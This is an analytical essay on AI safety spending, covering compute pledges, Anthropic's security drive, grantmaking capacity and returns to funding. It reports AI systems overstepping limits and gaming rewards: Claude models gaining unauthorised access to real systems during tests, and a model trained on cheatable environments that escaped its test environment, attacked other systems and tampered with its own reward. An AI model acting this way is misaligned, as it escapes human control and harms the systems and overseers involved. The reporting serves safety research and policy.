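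OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so the team's share of total compute could shrink as OpenAI acquired more. On the weakest reading of the promise, the team would get 5% of the original amount. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that would be 1.7% of the total after one year and 0.6% after two, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise in full.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. This might count towards the promise as Altman worded it. But the spending goes to monitoring today's models, whereas the Superalignment team was meant to solve a research problem.

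### Spending that follows the danger

In early April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer most teams had met the targets for returning to their previous work.

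On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake. Anthropic then paused some tests and training. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person.

The news of break-ins that followed Anthropic's surge of security work does not show that the work failed. More capable models made the company more worried about attacks and also made its test agents better at breaking into systems, so spending and incidents rose for the same reason. The engineers had also worked mainly on Anthropic's own systems, and the company admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The new defences may have worked where they were in place.

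Other spending followed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the extra money for AISI to concern about them. The same budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes closer scrutiny of AI safety after the companies' disclosures, though NVIDIA doesn't give the incidents as its reason for donating.

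AI safety spending is therefore endogenous, just as health spending is when governments send money to districts with more illness. Measuring outcomes by counting incidents makes the problem worse, because some of the money pays for finding them. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

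Suppose a company has 10 break-ins one year and more capable agents would have caused 30 the next, but new monitoring stops half of them, leaving 15. Suppose the company noticed only 3 of the first 10, but the monitoring helps it notice 12 of the 15. It would then record four times as many break-ins in the year it spent more, even though the spending prevented 15.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Its models train on tasks in environments that reward success, but faults in some environments let a model earn the reward by cheating. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating or broken tasks, and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them.

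To see what happens without such checks, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model before this training and several models Anthropic has released didn't misbehave as much.

This experiment is good evidence that checking training environments prevents some bad behaviour, because the researchers controlled which environments the model saw. But they tested an extreme case, in which every added environment was faulty, and another AI simulated the systems under attack. The experiment also compares checking with almost no checking, so its result is closer to the average return on checking than to the benefit of hiring one more reviewer. Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and this seems to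 have been the problem at the margin. More automated warnings would do little good if people ignored them.

### People, mentors and chips

Whether more money would help depends partly on how many people can give it away sensibly. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving extended a deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. It expected a new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away $1 billion in a year takes between 10 and 33 people. Without enough grantmakers, the money often goes unspent for another year.

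Coefficient Giving also receives few promising applications for most of the projects it would like to fund. Its staff therefore look for founders and help them start organisations, which takes far more time per dollar than choosing among proposals.

Critics replied that several well-known safety organisations could each use another $10 million immediately. Coefficient Giving's side answered that some of them want to depend on it less, some are waiting for a review, and others could do useful work with the money, but not as good as the work its other grants fund. The two sides partly agree. Organisations can spend more, but Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to quickly find out which would spend the money well.

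Newcomers to research also need someone to teach them. Coefficient Giving calls finding mentors a frequent roadblock and funds MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. This figure doesn't measure how many people the programme added to the field, because MATS chooses people who already want such careers. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. A funder can't double the number of good mentors in a year, because people have to do research for some time before they can supervise it.

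Pay is another obstacle. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Charles Jones, whose model of AI safety spending supported such large budgets, is among the economists who recently left universities for AI companies. A university that matched the companies' pay could hire only about a third as many people with the same grant. Some of the money would also just move researchers between employers, which might not benefit the field.

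Chips are easier to buy. At $2.50 an hour, NVIDIA's $50 million a year would pay for 20 million chip-hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year. Chen and colleagues' week-long experiments on larger models used about 16,000 chip-hours each, so British researchers could run more than 1,200 such experiments a year. They would probably run out of people to design and check the experiments before they ran out of chips. AI agents could do part of that work, but mostly on problems that a computer can score.

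The supply of researchers seems less fixed than these difficulties imply. In the conference count, accepted safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, mostly without visible support from the field's usual funders. Some researchers may have relabelled existing work, but thousands of machine-learning researchers can evidently start writing about safety within a few years. They may not choose the subjects that matter most to people worried about catastrophes. Of the papers, 657 are on interpretability and only nine are on keeping control of AI systems that try to subvert safeguards.

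### Views on the next dollar

Donors influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar, often assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Researchers who compared AI safety with preparations for global food shortages, for example, assumed this for roughly the first $3 billion spent on safety.

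Under this rule, the estimated benefit of a donation can change almost threefold depending on whose work the donor counts. If the field already spends $1 billion a year, another $100 million is about 14% of a doubling. If it spends $3 billion once we include the companies' own work, the same $100 million is only about 5%. The estimated benefit also falls if the money sits unspent until a grantmaker allocates it, or if it goes into higher salaries.

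Some people who accept logarithmic returns in general suspect that returns rise at first, perhaps over the first $100 million or the first 100 researchers. A new field has few mentors, tools or agreed methods, and early grants that help build these make later grants more useful. Others add that AI safety has no settled theory, so it may have no easy problems to solve first.

The field as a whole has probably passed the stage of rising returns, with about $1 billion a year from one foundation and nearly 1,000 conference papers, but parts of it may not have. Coefficient Giving considers research on controlling uncooperative AI among the most promising directions, yet the conference count includes nine papers on it in eight years. That figure understates the work, since safety researchers publish much of it elsewhere, but we would most expect rising returns in a small subject with few senior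 people.

Returns can also rise because AI improves. Coefficient Giving writes that it was slow to act on its view that more capable models were making technical safety research more productive. Such a change would raise returns at every level of spending, so a dollar could buy more this year than last even though the field had grown.

Coefficient Giving makes a more specific claim about other donors. It says that it can typically recommend grants to them that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gives four reasons:

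- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising groups, including some conservative ones.
- Policy groups have more influence if their money comes from varied sources.
- Other donors may notice opportunities that Coefficient Giving misses.
- The field is short of money relative to the size of the risk.

The last reason would apply equally to Good Ventures' own grants, so it can't explain why an outside dollar does more. The second is stronger, and some arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose a policy group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures. Each outside dollar then allows Good Ventures to give another dollar, which it takes from the least valuable grant it would otherwise have made. The outside donor has added two dollars' worth of the policy group's work and removed one dollar's worth of that marginal grant:

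| Value of the group's work, relative to the marginal grant | Value added by the outside dollar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |

The matching achieves nothing by itself. The claimed multiple of two to five would hold if the group's work were 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as the marginal grant, which is plausible for a good organisation that can't accept more from its main funder. According to one rough estimate from a grant round at another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, groups outside Good Ventures' reach also had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get money. Those groups receive no matching dollar, so their multiple would be 1.5 to 3.

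Coefficient Giving was looking for co-funders when it made this claim, and it published no calculation. The advantage should also shrink as other donors fill the best funding gaps. By 2026 dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, and many would need advice from the same few grantmakers.

A more pessimistic group sees little value in funding more experiments, partly because companies already run many of them. This group also thinks an AI's abilities could suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not, in which case tests on today's models would reveal little about the systems that matter. Others reply that compute usually costs much less than the researcher who uses it, so a project that justifies a researcher's salary also justifies spending $10,000 on compute.

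Companies can run some safety experiments that outsiders can't. Anthropic could run its experiment on cheating because it had 80 faulty environments from its own training, which an outside charity couldn't have bought. Outsiders can check claims that companies have reasons to exaggerate, but they sometimes lack the access they need. For instance, OpenAI has published a measure of its models' progress that third parties can't verify because it depends on the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Money for independent experiments may therefore buy little unless companies also give the experimenters access. Even with access, no existing data can settle whether an AI's abilities will make the sudden leap that the pessimists expect.

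Some safety spending may even increase the risk. A few people in the field doubt that past efforts, apart from recruiting and training researchers, have done more good than harm. Critics of Coefficient Giving cite its early grant to OpenAI, which later led the race to build more capable models.

Safety work can speed up capabilities because a more reliable model is also a better product. When Anthropic repaired its broken training tasks, it presumably made training more effective as well as safer. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, but brings dangerous AI forward by a month. If other researchers would have used that month to lower the chance by 0.2 percentage points, the grant raises the risk by 0.1 points overall. Nobody can calculate the net effect of a real grant, but whether it raises or lowers risk clearly depends on the project. Programmes that train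 researchers are hard to judge because their graduates often join AI companies, where they may make models safer, more capable or both.

### Competition, law and the pace of development

Factors outside the health service, such as income and education, affect death rates. Competition, law and the pace of development may similarly affect AI risk, because they influence how much companies spend on safety and whether they act on safety researchers' findings.

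Caution can put an AI developer behind its competitors. If OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead applied to all its compute, and that compute doubled every year, the company would lose about three months of growth, a delay that a rival doing no monitoring would avoid. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that Meta was speeding up during an earlier slowdown at OpenAI in August.

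Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company had hoped such promises would lead to laws or a treaty, but none had followed. He also argued that a company that stopped alone would lose its influence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the original policy, said it had created pressure to understate models' abilities in risk assessments. A burdensome safety rule can therefore make risk assessments less accurate, and a larger research budget would not fix that.

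A law that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of a new model because of cyber risks. Hashim describes this as a sign that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Such an order can change a company's behaviour within days, at almost no cost to a safety budget. Governments still need people who can tell which models are dangerous, so testing at institutes such as AISI becomes more valuable when officials have the power to act on the results. Rajkumar and Swaroop similarly found that public health spending saved more children in countries with better government.

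The pace of development determines how long safety work stays useful. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. It could have hired more reviewers, but it chose to stop making changes for a month so that its staff could catch up. Slowing development and spending more on safety can both achieve the same standard of checking.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, argues that AI companies need a change of culture as well as new rules. His statement is quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His view resembles the finding about hospitals that installed security software without changing how they worked. It is one insider's judgement, but he saw how OpenAI used its safety findings.

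The comparison with living conditions is imperfect. Higher incomes generally make people healthier, but an AI company's wealth may raise the risk, because the company can use it to build more powerful models as well as to pay for more safety research. A careless company could also harm everyone, whereas a family's poverty mostly harms that family. Average safety spending across the industry therefore matters less than what the least careful company with a powerful model does.

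Direct investment is also harder to separate from background conditions in AI safety. Evidence from safety researchers can persuade a government to pass a law, and a law can force companies to pay for more safety research. In Kenya, researchers could give cash to some villages and not to others while the hospitals stayed the same. But researchers can't vary an AI company's safety budget while holding competition constant, because there are only a few leading companies, they watch one another closely, and many of the same rules apply to all of them.

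Better disclosure would at least show what companies do when these conditions change. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish how much compute goes to each use. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20% when companies agree to slow down, and 51% then goes to serving customers. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, auditors could easily confirm a shift this large, but they couldn't tell whether a company that claimed to use 6% of its compute for safety was using any.
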